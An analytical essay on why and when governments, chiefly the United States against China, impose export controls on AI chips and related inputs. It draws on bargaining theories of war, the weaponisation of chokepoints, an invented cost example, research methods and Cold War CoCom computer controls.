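# When and why states and companies restrict rival AI developers

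## What counts as a restriction and what counts as a trigger

Governments, and sometimes companies, cut competitors off from the things they need to develop artificial intelligence. The United States has done this to China on a large scale since October 2022, and China has retaliated with measures of its own. The record only partly supports the common explanation that states act when a rival's strong new model or chip makes them fear for their lead. The United States tightened its control of chip sales to China within months of the Chinese company DeepSeek releasing its R1 model in January 2025, but it imposed no ban when Moonshot, another Chinese developer, later released Kimi K3.

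A restriction is a measure by which a state or company denies or limits a competitor's access to some input. A capability gain is a visible advance by the rival, such as a new model, chip or supercomputer. A trigger is the event or threshold without which a restriction would not have come when it did. American officials worried about Chinese AI long before R1, so that worry alone cannot explain why a measure came in one month and not a year earlier. Restrictions that a government loosened, or considered and dropped, also belong in the comparison, because almost any explanation can seem to fit if only the imposed ones are counted.

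### The inputs

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised processors, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast stacked memory, to run at full speed. Few firms can manufacture these chips, and even fewer can build the tools needed to make them. The Dutch company ASML is the sole supplier of the newest lithography machines, which print the circuits of cutting-edge chips, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). A chokepoint is a supply that one state or a few allies control and that a rival cannot soon replace.

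A developer without its own chips can still rent them in another country's data centre and use them over a network, which lawyers call remote access. It can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters. It can train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. It can also hire engineers who already know how to do the work.

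American controls reached these inputs one after another. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, began with chips, chipmaking tools and American help with chip production in China in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It added HBM in December 2024, in a rule published in the government's official journal, the Federal Register (2024). In January 2025 BIS placed controls on the weights (the trained parameters) of certain advanced closed models. Remote access came last, in November 2026, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes. The order makes some sense, because legislators wrote export law with physical goods such as chips in mind, and rented computing power doesn't cross a border in the sense that those goods do.

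### The instruments

An export control requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to a foreign country or person. How much it restricts depends on how officials review the applications. For advanced chips bound for China, they have generally applied a "presumption of denial", which makes the licence requirement a ban in practice, as CSIS notes. The government can therefore loosen a control without changing the list of controlled goods, and a count of the rules in force would miss the change. In January 2026 it loosened the control on chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 in this way, moving applications for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review, provided the sellers met certain conditions (Federal Register, 2026).

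Other controls depend on who the buyer is or how the goods will be used. Exporters need a licence to send controlled items to foreign organisations on the Entity List, such as Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company. End-use controls cover goods that are not on any control list when the exporter knows they will be used for a forbidden purpose, such as producing advanced chips in China. BIS can also require American citizens and companies to get a licence for their work, even when the equipment they service is entirely foreign.

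The foreign direct product rule reaches furthest, because it applies American controls to goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology or software. In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any American-origin chip, a category that includes chips made on American machines. According to CSIS, that covers practically every chip in the world. No ally has a meaningful equivalent. Allied governments rely mostly on jointly agreed lists, above all those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which works by consensus and includes Russia. Adding a new item to its lists can take up to three years.

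An is-informed letter is much faster. BIS regulations allow the agency to notify a single company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement binds that company from then on, and the public may hear of it only if the company discloses it. BIS sent such letters to chip companies in 2022 ahead of the October rule, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). Fischer, the lawyer in the title, described the letters as a way for BIS to get ahead of its slower efforts to regulate new technologies.

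Companies can impose their own restrictions through their terms of service, the contract a customer accepts on signing up. A developer can forbid customers to distil its model, refuse users from certain countries, or close a competitor's account. It can do this without a statute or public comment, and it can change the terms whenever it likes.

### From draft to rule

The time it takes to make a rule limits what could have triggered it. A long technical regulation issued this week, for example, cannot be a response to last week's news.

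The Commerce Department rarely decides alone. BIS replaced its measure of computer speed in 2006 after a group that included the Departments of Defense, State and Energy judged the old one outdated, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). Agencies can also disagree. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the remote access rule of November 2026. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets that wording as a sign of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule.

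Many American agencies collect comments on a proposed rule before issuing a binding one. For urgent controls, BIS uses an interim final rule, which becomes binding before BIS collects comments. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised its October 2022 rule, BIS argued that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key tools and stockpile parts. Events abroad support this argument. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their own controls on chipmaking tools in March 2023 but did not begin enforcing them until July (Japan) and September (the Netherlands). Chinese imports of such tools in June and July rose from $2.9 billion in 2022 to $5 billion in 2023, and most came from those two countries, according to a *Financial Times* analysis that CSIS cites.

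Speed has a cost for anyone who studies timing, because the drafting happens out of sight. The first date the public sees is usually the release, and by then the decision is weeks or months old. After release come further dates:

| Step | October 2022 rule and its revision |
|---|---|
| BIS releases the first rule | 7 October 2022 |
| Federal Register publishes it | 13 October 2022 |
| BIS receives comments | 43 submissions on 78 topics |
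| BIS releases the revision; new Entity List entries take effect at once | 17 October 2023 |
| Federal Register publishes the revision | 25 October 2023 |
| Most of the revision takes effect | 17 November 2023 |

*BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), a law firm's note, gives the October 2023 release date and the split in effective dates. Licensing begins once a rule is in force. Under the regulation as CustomsMobile reproduces it, a licence applicant for advanced AI chips must attach a purchase order and state the shipment's total computing power, and BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity ordered.

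The whole path can take weeks or years. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow H200 sales, and the rule followed 36 days later, on 13 January 2026, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). That change was narrow, and the president had already made the decision. Restricting remote access took much longer. A commenter on the October 2022 rule warned that Chinese users could rent computing power elsewhere. BIS replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern and asked for advice on how to regulate, but the rule came three years later. Legal doubt was part of the reason. BIS had earlier advised that a company renting out computing power exports nothing to its customer, and it had supported a bill in Congress that would have settled the matter, according to WilmerHale.

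A broad rule takes more than ten days to draft, so if one comes out ten days after a rival releases a new model, the release did not start the drafting. It may have hurried the signing or changed a number in the rule. Officials can write an is-informed letter in ten days, so the release could have prompted one. A gap of a year is weak evidence either way, because many other events will have happened in that time.

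Even the date a rule takes legal effect can be misleading. The AI Diffusion Rule, which contained the controls on model weights, took effect in January 2025 but gave companies until 15 May to comply. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS then announced it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew it only in November 2026, so the rule remained law for about a year and a half without being enforced.

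### Measuring a chip

To write a control on chips, officials need a number that separates the chips they want to keep back from ordinary ones. Since October 2023 the main number has been total processing performance (TPP). BIS defines it as

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length},$$

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. One such operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and AI training consists largely of these. The factor of 2 is there because manufacturers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Where a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts.

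Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models, performs roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That is about 500 MacTOPS, so its TPP is 2 × 500 × 16, or about 16,000. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that the November 2026 rule's limit of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, which also implies about 16,000 TPP per chip. The October 2023 rule set its single-chip threshold at 4,800 TPP, less than a third of an H100's.

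A limit on speed per chip leaves an obvious way around it, which is to buy more and smaller chips. BIS therefore added performance density:

$$\text{performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{chip area in mm}^2}.$$

Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip falls under the strictest control if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. Density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only logic made with modern non-planar transistors. Suppose a designer splits a chip with a TPP of 4,800 into three, each with a TPP of 1,600 and an area of 270 square millimetres. Each is far below 4,800, and together they can do the work of the original. But each has a density of about 5.93, so all three still need a licence. A designer could avoid the strictest control by spreading the same performance over a larger area, though the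 chip would be more expensive and less efficient.

TPP measures a chip's theoretical peak performance and ignores memory, which often determines how fast the chip works in practice. The January 2026 rule therefore requires both a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second for case-by-case review. Such measures also become outdated. The formula that the government abandoned in 2006 had come to treat machines built from cheap, widely sold processors much like specialised high-end computers.

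### Four meanings of "trigger"

People use "trigger" to mean an underlying cause, the event that started a decision process, a numerical threshold, or the reason a government gives in public. The October 2023 revision, for example, has all four.

The underlying cause of the controls was the American wish to stay ahead of China in a technology with military uses. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said in December 2023, "No way are we going to let them catch up." Because that wish existed before 2022 and after 2023, it helps explain why there were controls but does little to explain their dates.

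The opening event is what led officials to consider a restriction. By its own account, BIS had found that chips just outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". According to CSIS, Nvidia and other American designers had kept selling such chips to Chinese customers. If BIS's account is complete, the opening event was a gap in the first restriction and involved no gain in Chinese capability. But agencies have reason to give tidy accounts of their decisions, so drafts and memoranda would be better evidence than the published text.

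Lawyers often use "trigger" to mean a threshold, such as 4,800 TPP, that determines which sales need a licence once a rule exists. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), for example, uses "license trigger" for the 12 million TPP limit on remote access. A threshold would explain the timing of a restriction only if a government had committed itself beforehand to act when the rival crossed it. The TPP limits do not work like that, since they measure the goods an exporter sells, regardless of what the buyer can already do.

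BIS publicly gave military reasons for its rules. At a briefing on the first rule, BIS (2022) pointed to China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which aims to remove the barriers between military and civilian research. These reasons may be sincere, but they also have to fit the law. The power to control the work of American citizens and companies had traditionally covered weapons of mass destruction, and in October 2022 BIS made the novel judgement that helping China to produce advanced chips could amount to support for such weapons. In 2023 it described its concerns as consistent with those of the year before, so its stated reasons cannot explain why the second rule came a year after the first.

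## Why a state would act sooner or later: the competing explanations

The United States consistently wanted to stay ahead of China, so an explanation of when it acted has to identify something that changed. Scholars of war, trade and technology have proposed several candidates, but most were writing about invasions, tariffs or financial networks. Applying their arguments to the timing of chip controls therefore goes partly beyond what they wrote.

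### Acting before the balance shifts

A war or an embargo destroys things both sides value, so there should always be some settlement both would have preferred. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives the commitment problem as one reason states fail to reach it. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to press its advantage later, but no court can enforce the promise, and once the state is strong it will have every reason to demand more. The declining state knows this and may prefer to fight while its odds are still good. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace it will have to accept once the rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

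In his model, two states divide a stake worth 1 in each period, and the winner of a war takes the whole stake for good. The rising state would win a war with probability p₁ now and with a higher probability p₂ from the next period on. War costs the declining state an amount c, and both states value a payoff in the next period at a fraction δ of the same payoff today. The declining state attacks at once if

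$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c\,(1-\delta)^2 .$$

In an example with invented numbers, the rising state's chance of winning a war is 0.3 now (p₁) and 0.6 next period (p₂), the discount factor (δ) is 0.9, and the declining state loses 2 by fighting (c). The stake is worth 1 per period, or 10 over all periods after discounting. If the declining state fights now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most the entire stake this period, worth 1. After that, the rising state will concede only what the declining state could get by fighting later, 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2, which is worth 1.8 today. Waiting therefore yields at most 2.8, so the declining state fights. If the rising state's chance of winning had stayed at 0.3, waiting would have yielded up to 5.5, and the declining state would have had no reason to fight.

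Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that whether states fight depends on how fast power shifts. They fight when power shifts by more in one period than they would save by settling. If war destroys a tenth of the stake and both sides are patient, a shift of more than about 11 percentage points in the probability of winning is enough. A decline of the same size spread over many years might never cause a war. The stronger state attacks before the shift, so a restriction that followed this logic would also come before the shift.

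Fearon also considered bargains over things that are themselves sources of power. His example is territory, but advanced chips also fit, since selling them strengthens the buyer in the next round of bargaining. Powell reports that in Fearon's later work on this problem, the states never fight if each concession shifts the odds only a little, and the weakening side keeps giving ground. Fighting requires a concession that shifts the odds sharply, such as a mountain pass that transforms the military position of whoever holds it. By analogy, a government could go on selling slightly better chips for years and refuse only the generation it expected to give the buyer a leap in power.

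Liu and Wen, in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, applied the model to trade. Their "war" can be an embargo, sanctions or a prohibitive tariff, so it resembles an export control. They add a trade barrier that the rising state can keep or remove. A barrier shrinks the market the two states are competing for, so the declining state has less to win from a trade war. A larger power shift or a lower cost of fighting makes a trade war more likely. Liu and Wen use this to explain why the United States tolerated China's growth from 1972 until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, but opened a trade war in 2018, after the barriers had fallen and trade had boomed.

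The model fits the timing only loosely. In it, both states know in advance how large the shift will be, and the declining state strikes before it happens. By 2018, however, China had been growing as a member of the World Trade Organization for 17 years. Liu and Wen answer that the speed of the change surprised everyone, but their model does not allow for surprise.

Fearon is cautious about how much the preventive motive explains. German leaders in 1914 feared the further growth of Russian power, but he thinks it hard to argue that this fear produced the war by itself. It made them more willing to take risks once a crisis had begun for other reasons. If export controls work the same way, fear of a rival's rise would make a government receptive to a restriction, but something else would determine the timing. The theory also explains little about retaliation. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out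 in *An Economic Theory of War* that these models imply that rising states keep the peace, whereas Germany and Japan went to war while they were weak and rising.

### Using a chokepoint while it lasts

A state may worry about losing a particular source of leverage over its rival, as well as about the decline in overall strength that Fearon described. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argued that global networks concentrate on a few hubs, such as SWIFT, which carries messages between banks. A state with legal power over a hub can watch the traffic through it or shut a rival out, if its own laws and institutions allow this. They remarked that existing theory gave little guidance on when states would use such leverage, and their own argument is clearer about which states can act than about when they will.

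If a state's leverage decays, that decay should help predict when the state will act. Arindam Goswami, an analyst at the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, argues in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* that coercion eventually splits the network and encourages alternatives, which wear down the position of the state that used it. The political scientist Miles Evers makes a similar argument in an interview for the Cato Institute's *The Economic War on China Is Self-Defeating*, describing American pressure as driving away allies and businesses and leaving China room to innovate. *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, is more favourable to economic coercion but still warns that the United States must learn to use its power "without eroding its foundations".

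When a government should act depends on why its leverage decays. If using a chokepoint destroys it, the government should save it for the moment of greatest need. If the rival is building a replacement anyway, unused leverage is lost, and the government should act while it can. Either way, the rival's progress on substitutes matters more than its progress on AI. A working Chinese lithography machine should concern officials more than a good Chinese chatbot, and restrictions should come before the machine works. Once it does, the seller has a reason to loosen the control and recover what sales it can.

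Goswami finds that denial works best when the states that control the supply act together, and that a state acting alone usually achieves much less. A government that wants its allies to join may therefore have to wait for them while its leverage shrinks.

### When civilian and military buyers look alike

Kot's Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), attributes the change to the rival's institutions. Its central term is distinguishability, meaning how easily one state can tell another's military uses of a technology from its civilian ones. This depends partly on the technology, but also on how far private firms must serve the state and how closely civilian and military industry are linked.

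Since the 1990s, American policy had been to approve exports for civilian use in China and deny those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. Officials can apply such a policy only if they can tell who will use an export and for what. In Kot's account, they lost confidence that they could tell. As Xi Jinping's government drew firms, universities and the armed forces closer together, the United States moved from controls on particular users to restrictions on the whole country.

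If Kot is right, a new Chinese model should matter little without evidence that the army can use it, while a reform that ties companies to the army should matter a great deal even in a year without technical news. Kot's argument explains the form of the October 2022 rule better than its date, because the ties had been growing for decades. Kot acknowledges that a study of a single case limits how far the argument generalises. Kot also says the relationship may be spurious, because American officials who had come to see China as a threat might have both doubted its civilian buyers and restricted its imports for that reason.

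### Firms that resist

Governments that want to restrict sales have to deal with the sellers. Chen and Evers (2023), in *Wars without Gun Smoke*, argue that high-value businesses in the dominant power tend to oppose their state's economic coercion because they bear its costs, while low-value businesses in the rising power tend to cooperate with their government because they benefit. Nvidia, with its large Chinese sales, fits the first group, and a Chinese firm that gains customers when imports stop fits the second.

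The dominant state would therefore act later than its security officials want, and with exemptions, while the rising state would find it easier to retaliate. Restrictions would come when the companies have least to lose, perhaps because the Chinese market has already closed to them or because the rule still lets them sell a weaker product. Restrictions would loosen as the companies' losses mount. A rival's gains could lead to looser or tighter controls, since exporters can cite them as proof that the controls have failed and officials can cite them as proof that the controls are too weak.

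Elections can matter as well as sales. Powell extends his model by dividing a state into two factions, and shows that the one in power may choose a conflict that leaves the whole country poorer if winning improves the faction's chances of staying in office. The equivalent for chips would be a control imposed when a government needed to look tough, regardless of what the rival had built that year.

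### Recognising the challenger late

Fearon and Powell explain why a dominant state would act early. Duan, in *Power transition in process* (2025), asks why it often fails to act at all, and gives three reasons. The challenger is hard to identify, especially when it accommodates the stronger state to avoid early hostility. The dominant power can also take its position for granted and fail to give lesser states good reasons to follow it. And a third country can distract it. Liu and Wen's history contains an example. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union was the main adversary of the United States, which made China worth courting.

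A state that recognises its challenger late will also restrict it late, after the challenger makes a gain too obvious to explain away. This explanation makes the timing depend more on a rival's gains than the others do. Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War gives it some support. Russian leaders refused to compromise in 1903 because they believed Japan was weak. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved, but they could not have proved it to the Russians without revealing how they planned to win.

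AI developers have less to hide than armies. They publish test results, and sometimes whole models, to win customers. There is also evidence that Washington recognised China's rise early. Liu and Wen quote Mickey Kantor, President Clinton's trade representative and then commerce secretary, as saying that American leaders expected China to become the world's second power. According to Liu and Wen, those leaders misjudged how fast this would happen. The late-recognition argument therefore works better for a sudden advance in one technology than for the rise of a country that officials had been watching for decades.

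### Summits and scandals

Governments can also use restrictions as a bargaining tool with their rivals. In Fearon's work on signals, rivals discount mere announcements because any state will claim to be resolute if the claim might win it a better deal. A government that bans sales by one of its own most valuable companies accepts a loss, which makes its resolve easier to believe, and it can later offer to lift the ban in exchange for something. Restrictions used this way should cluster before negotiations and loosen during or after them, and their timing should depend little on the rival's latest model.

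Scandals work differently, by revealing that an existing arrangement has failed. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium produced in a Canadian-supplied research reactor with heavy water from the United States. Both the reactor and the heavy water had been supplied for peaceful purposes. The main supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their safeguards and export controls. Goswami concludes that denial regimes "often react to events rather than anticipate them".

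The Indian test both demonstrated a new capability and exposed a leak, and cases like this are hard to classify. The content of the response helps somewhat. If the new rule closes the route by which the goods leaked, the exposure probably mattered. If it covers inputs unrelated to the leak, fear of the new capability is the likelier reason.

A rival's gain may also lead to no restriction. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States created NASA, changed its science teaching and began the Apollo programme. Goswami concludes from this that a country frightened by a breakthrough often changes itself more than it changes its rival. A study that counted only new controls would miss the American response to Sputnik.

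### A threshold for sabotage

None of these writers names a line that a rival must not cross. Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI) come closer in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a state that bids for sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) to provoke sabotage by its rivals, who would fear that the project might succeed and let its owner dominate them, or that the owner might lose control of it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and hold that it already describes relations between the leading powers.

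Their proposed responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage of training runs, then open cyberattacks, and finally strikes on data centres. These responses do not include chip controls, which they recommend mainly for keeping AI away from terrorists and small rogue states. The proposal still bears on the timing of restrictions, because it implies that a project can expect sabotage before it nears completion, as soon as any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk.

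That threshold depends on what foreign officials believe, and nobody has put a number on it. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining thresholds and signalling intent among the "wicked problems", open-ended ones with no clear test of success. A state can't reliably stay below a threshold it doesn't know. By Fearon's reasoning, it would also doubt a rival that announced one, since every state wants others to think it would act early. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to help states tell a destabilising project from an ordinary consumer service, which would at least give officials some evidence for their beliefs.

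The argument also depends on AI shifting power suddenly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's commitment problem to the period before one state develops superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Developing superintelligence would be the large, fast shift in power that Powell's condition requires. If each new model brings only a modest advantage, the condition may never hold, and a rival has no obvious last moment at which to strike. Even a state that expects a sudden shift may not act. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but China tested a bomb in 1964.

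### An invented example: impose now or wait a year

A government that fears its rival might act at once or wait, and an example with invented numbers shows how the same aims can lead to either choice. The example covers three years, and a chip control costs $10 billion in lost sales for each year it is in force. Imposing the control now delays the rival by 24 months. Imposing it in a year delays the rival by only 12 months, because the rival has used the time to stockpile chips and develop its own. In either case, the control must stay in force until the end of the three years to achieve the delay.

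Nobody yet knows what a month of delay is worth. It may be worth 2v or nothing, with equal odds, so the average is v. Suppose the answer becomes known after a year, when the rival releases a strong new model that shows a lead in AI has real military and commercial value.

If the government can never lift the control, imposing it now brings 24 months at an average of v and costs 30:

$$24v - 30 .$$

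If it waits, there is a half chance that delay turns out to be worthless, and then it does nothing and pays nothing. Otherwise it imposes the control for the remaining two years, at a cost of 20, and gains 12 months worth 2v each. The expected result is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(12 \times 2v - 20) = 12v - 10 .$$

Waiting is better than doing nothing when v is above 10/12, or about 0.83. Imposing the control now is better than waiting when 24v − 30 exceeds 12v − 10, which happens when v is above 20/12, or about 1.67. Between those values, the best policy is to wait for the news.

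Now let the government lift the control after a year if delay proves worthless. It then loses only 10 in the bad case, so imposing the control now is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(24 \times 2v - 30) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(-10) = 24v - 20 .$$

Acting at once is worth exactly twice as much as waiting, so if waiting has any value, it is better to act at once.

| Average value of a month's delay (v) | Impose now, never lift | Wait a year, then decide | Impose now, free to lift after a year |
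|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −18 | 0 | −8 |
| 1.0 | −6 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 8 | 16 |
| 2.0 | 18 | 14 | 28 |

In the row for 1.5, a permanent control would be worth adopting immediately, but the government does better by waiting, because half the time it avoids spending 30 for no benefit. It has the policy ready and is waiting to learn whether the policy is worth the expense. An outsider who saw it do nothing for a year and then act soon after a rival's release might conclude that the release had frightened it into a new policy.

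The range of v in which waiting is best is sensitive to the assumptions. If the chokepoint is closing quickly, so that a control imposed in a year delays the rival by only 6 months, waiting is never best and the government acts now for any v above 1.25. If the government can lift a control but loses 10 in political trouble by doing so, waiting is best again for v between 0.83 and 1.25. A rival's gain is therefore most likely to trigger a control when controls are expensive and hard to undo, the chokepoint is durable, and officials are unsure how much a lead is worth. The example leaves out retaliation and the chance that the control itself speeds up the rival's search for substitutes.

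### How researchers study timing

Process tracing is the method that Kot uses. The researcher reconstructs a decision from documents, speeches and interviews, and asks at each step which explanation the evidence fits. The most useful evidence is something that one explanation leads us to expect and the others do not. A draft dated before the rival's new model, for instance, rules out the model as the event that started the work. It helps to decide in advance what would count against each explanation:

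| Explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Preventive action | Officials expected the rival's rise to level off when they imposed the restriction |
| Closing leverage | The rival already had a working substitute |
| Distinguishability | Officials could still tell civilian from military buyers but restricted the whole country |
| Business politics | The government overrode the firms with most to lose at the height of their sales and gave them nothing in return |
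| Late recognition | Officials had warned of the same capability, and drafted the same rule, long before the gain |
| Bargaining and scandal | Officials had fixed the text and date before the talks or the exposure |

Process tracing is slow, and governments keep the best documents secret for decades. A researcher can instead use event windows, counting the restrictions that fall within a fixed number of days after each gain by the rival. The count means little without an estimate of how many would fall there by chance. If a rival releases six notable models a year, and the windows last 30 days without overlapping, they cover 180 days of the year, so about half of all restrictions would fall in a window even if their timing had nothing to do with the releases. Shorter windows reduce this problem but miss restrictions that took longer to draft.

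Statistical models of which companies a government lists compare the listed companies with those it left alone. For each company in each year, the researcher records whether the government put it on a list, along with traits such as its military contracts, size and chip quality, and then estimates how the chance of listing varies with each trait. But firms that make the best chips may also do the most work for the state, which would make it hard to tell which trait led to the listing. Officials may also have acted on intelligence that outside researchers cannot see.

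In a simulation, people or AI models play the governments, and the researcher changes only the rival's capability between runs. No other method can vary the suspected trigger while holding everything else fixed. But the players have no exporters lobbying them and no lawyers telling them what the law allows, so their choices are better evidence of how they reason about a rival than of what a real government would do.

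### Counting the restrictions that never came

The easiest way to study restrictions, listing them and looking at what happened just before each one, can suggest a pattern that doesn't exist. In a hypothetical record of 60 half-years, the rival made a notable gain in 40. The government imposed a restriction in 8 of those 40 and in 4 of the other 20. A researcher who starts from the 12 restrictions finds that two-thirds of them came in a half-year with a gain, and may well report that gains trigger restrictions. But the government acted in one-fifth of half-years whether or not there was a gain, so the two-thirds figure reflects only how often the rival made gains.

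Researchers can avoid this problem by starting from the gains and choosing which to include by a rule set before looking at what governments did, such as counting every Chinese model above a certain score on a certain test. Otherwise they will tend to remember the releases that drew attention in Washington, which are the ones most likely to have been followed by a restriction.

Fearon's theory also makes it harder to test whether a rival's gains trigger restrictions, because a rising state that expects to be attacked can have a reason to limit its own strength. He reads the old European custom of "compensation", in which a power that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, as an example of this. Liu and Wen's rising state likewise keeps a costly trade barrier to avoid a trade war. In such cases the rival makes no dramatic gain and the stronger state imposes no restriction, although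 fear of one shaped what both did. Only a gain that no restriction followed is clear evidence against the idea that gains are triggers, and even then the researcher has to check whether the government drafted a control and dropped it in return for a concession.

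## Computer exports to the Soviet bloc and China before 2022

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies kept joint lists of goods whose sale to communist countries they restricted, and computers were among the most disputed items. The outcome of that contest is known, and governments have since released many of the papers behind it, so researchers can use several decades of records to test whether controls follow a rival's gains.

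### How items entered and left the lists

The allies worked through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they set up by informal agreement in 1949, according to the National Academies. Its members, who included Japan and most NATO countries, met regularly in Paris. No treaty bound them, and every decision had to be unanimous. They seldom argued over CoCom's lists of munitions and nuclear materials. Most of their disputes concerned a third list, of industrial goods with both civilian and military uses, which included computers.

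Members reviewed each list every three years. According to the CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, a briefing from the early 1980s, they had to judge both how an item might serve the Soviet military and how well the Soviet Union could already make it. Soviet progress was therefore a reason to take an item off the list, since the Soviet Union then had its own substitute. The CIA listed growing Soviet capability among the reasons controls had loosened up to 1979, along with new suppliers outside CoCom and the allies' wish for trade during détente, the easing of East-West tension in the 1970s. This runs against the common explanation, at least for goods the rival has learned to make, though a Soviet advance could still have led members to tighten control of the next, better product.

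A CoCom member could also ask for an exception to sell a listed item, for example by showing that it was no longer militarily important. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now*, which compares CoCom with today's controls on China, reports that exceptions reached thousands a year in the 1970s. The American firm Bryant Grinder used one to sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

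### The ceiling for computers

CoCom measured a computer by its processing data rate, roughly the number of bits its processor could handle per second. Ahead of the 1974 review, Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, signed a memorandum that quadrupled the American ceiling on this rate for routine sales. The CIA's declassified file *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976) includes the text. Buyers had to promise peaceful use and let the seller's staff inspect the machine up to once a month.

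In 1984 CoCom raised its own ceiling on computer exports by half, according to a press report from the time, *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*. Commerce Department officials called the new figure "a de facto informal threshold" for closer scrutiny and denied that it was a red line, according to *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*.

| Rule | Ceiling | Treatment of sales |
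|---|---|---|
| American policy before the 1974 decision | 8 million bits per second | "Easy access" up to the ceiling |
| American decision for the 1974 CoCom review | 32 million bits per second | Approval 28 days after submission to CoCom, with inspections; case-by-case review above the ceiling |
| CoCom agreement of 1984 | 48 million bits per second | 30-day review, leaning towards approval, from 28 to 48 million; any of 15 members could veto a sale above that |
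| American rule for China, 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | No licence needed up to the ceiling |

The 1996 rule used a different unit, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), so its figures cannot be compared with the others.

Export controls could tighten even as the ceiling on computer speed rose, if computers improved faster than the ceiling. *Allies Curb Computers for Soviet* describes the 1984 agreement as the first major update of the computer rules since 1976. The ceiling rose from 32 million to 48 million between those years. If ordinary computers doubled in speed every two years over that period, a ceiling that kept pace would have risen sixteenfold, to 512 million. On that assumption, the Soviet bloc could buy a smaller share of the computers on the market in 1984 than in 1976. *Allies Agree to Restrict Computer Sales to East Bloc*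 reports that the agreement freed ordinary desktop machines but added controls on fast minicomputers, which could help to design semiconductors, and, for the first time, on some software.

Diplomacy could override the ceiling altogether. Kissinger's memorandum ended the practice of restricting computer sales to China more tightly than sales to the Soviet Union. In October 1976 President Ford went further and approved a sale to China by the American firm Control Data on terms that violated the memorandum's safeguards. The Secretary of State thought the sale would help foreign policy, and the Secretary of Defense judged that, with conditions, it would add little to Chinese military power.

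### What made the allies tighten

In 1976 a Defense Department task force argued in the Bucy Report that the government should worry less about finished products and more about the know-how for designing and making them. The task force warned that even commercial computers were a danger, because their widespread use would prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology. The Defense Department then drew up a list of critical technologies in fifteen broad areas. The report is a case of anticipation, because the aim was to preserve the American lead and no particular Soviet machine prompted it. Part of the policy was older, since Kissinger's memorandum had already kept production know-how under restriction.

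The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and some of its troops rode in trucks built at a plant that used Western equipment. The United States cut back scientific exchanges and pressed its allies to restrict even personal computers. It was responding to the invasion rather than to any advance in Soviet technology. Presidents Carter and Reagan also used export controls to protest against the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky and the crisis in Poland. The allies resented this use of CoCom, and CoCom's new computer rules came more than four years after the invasion.

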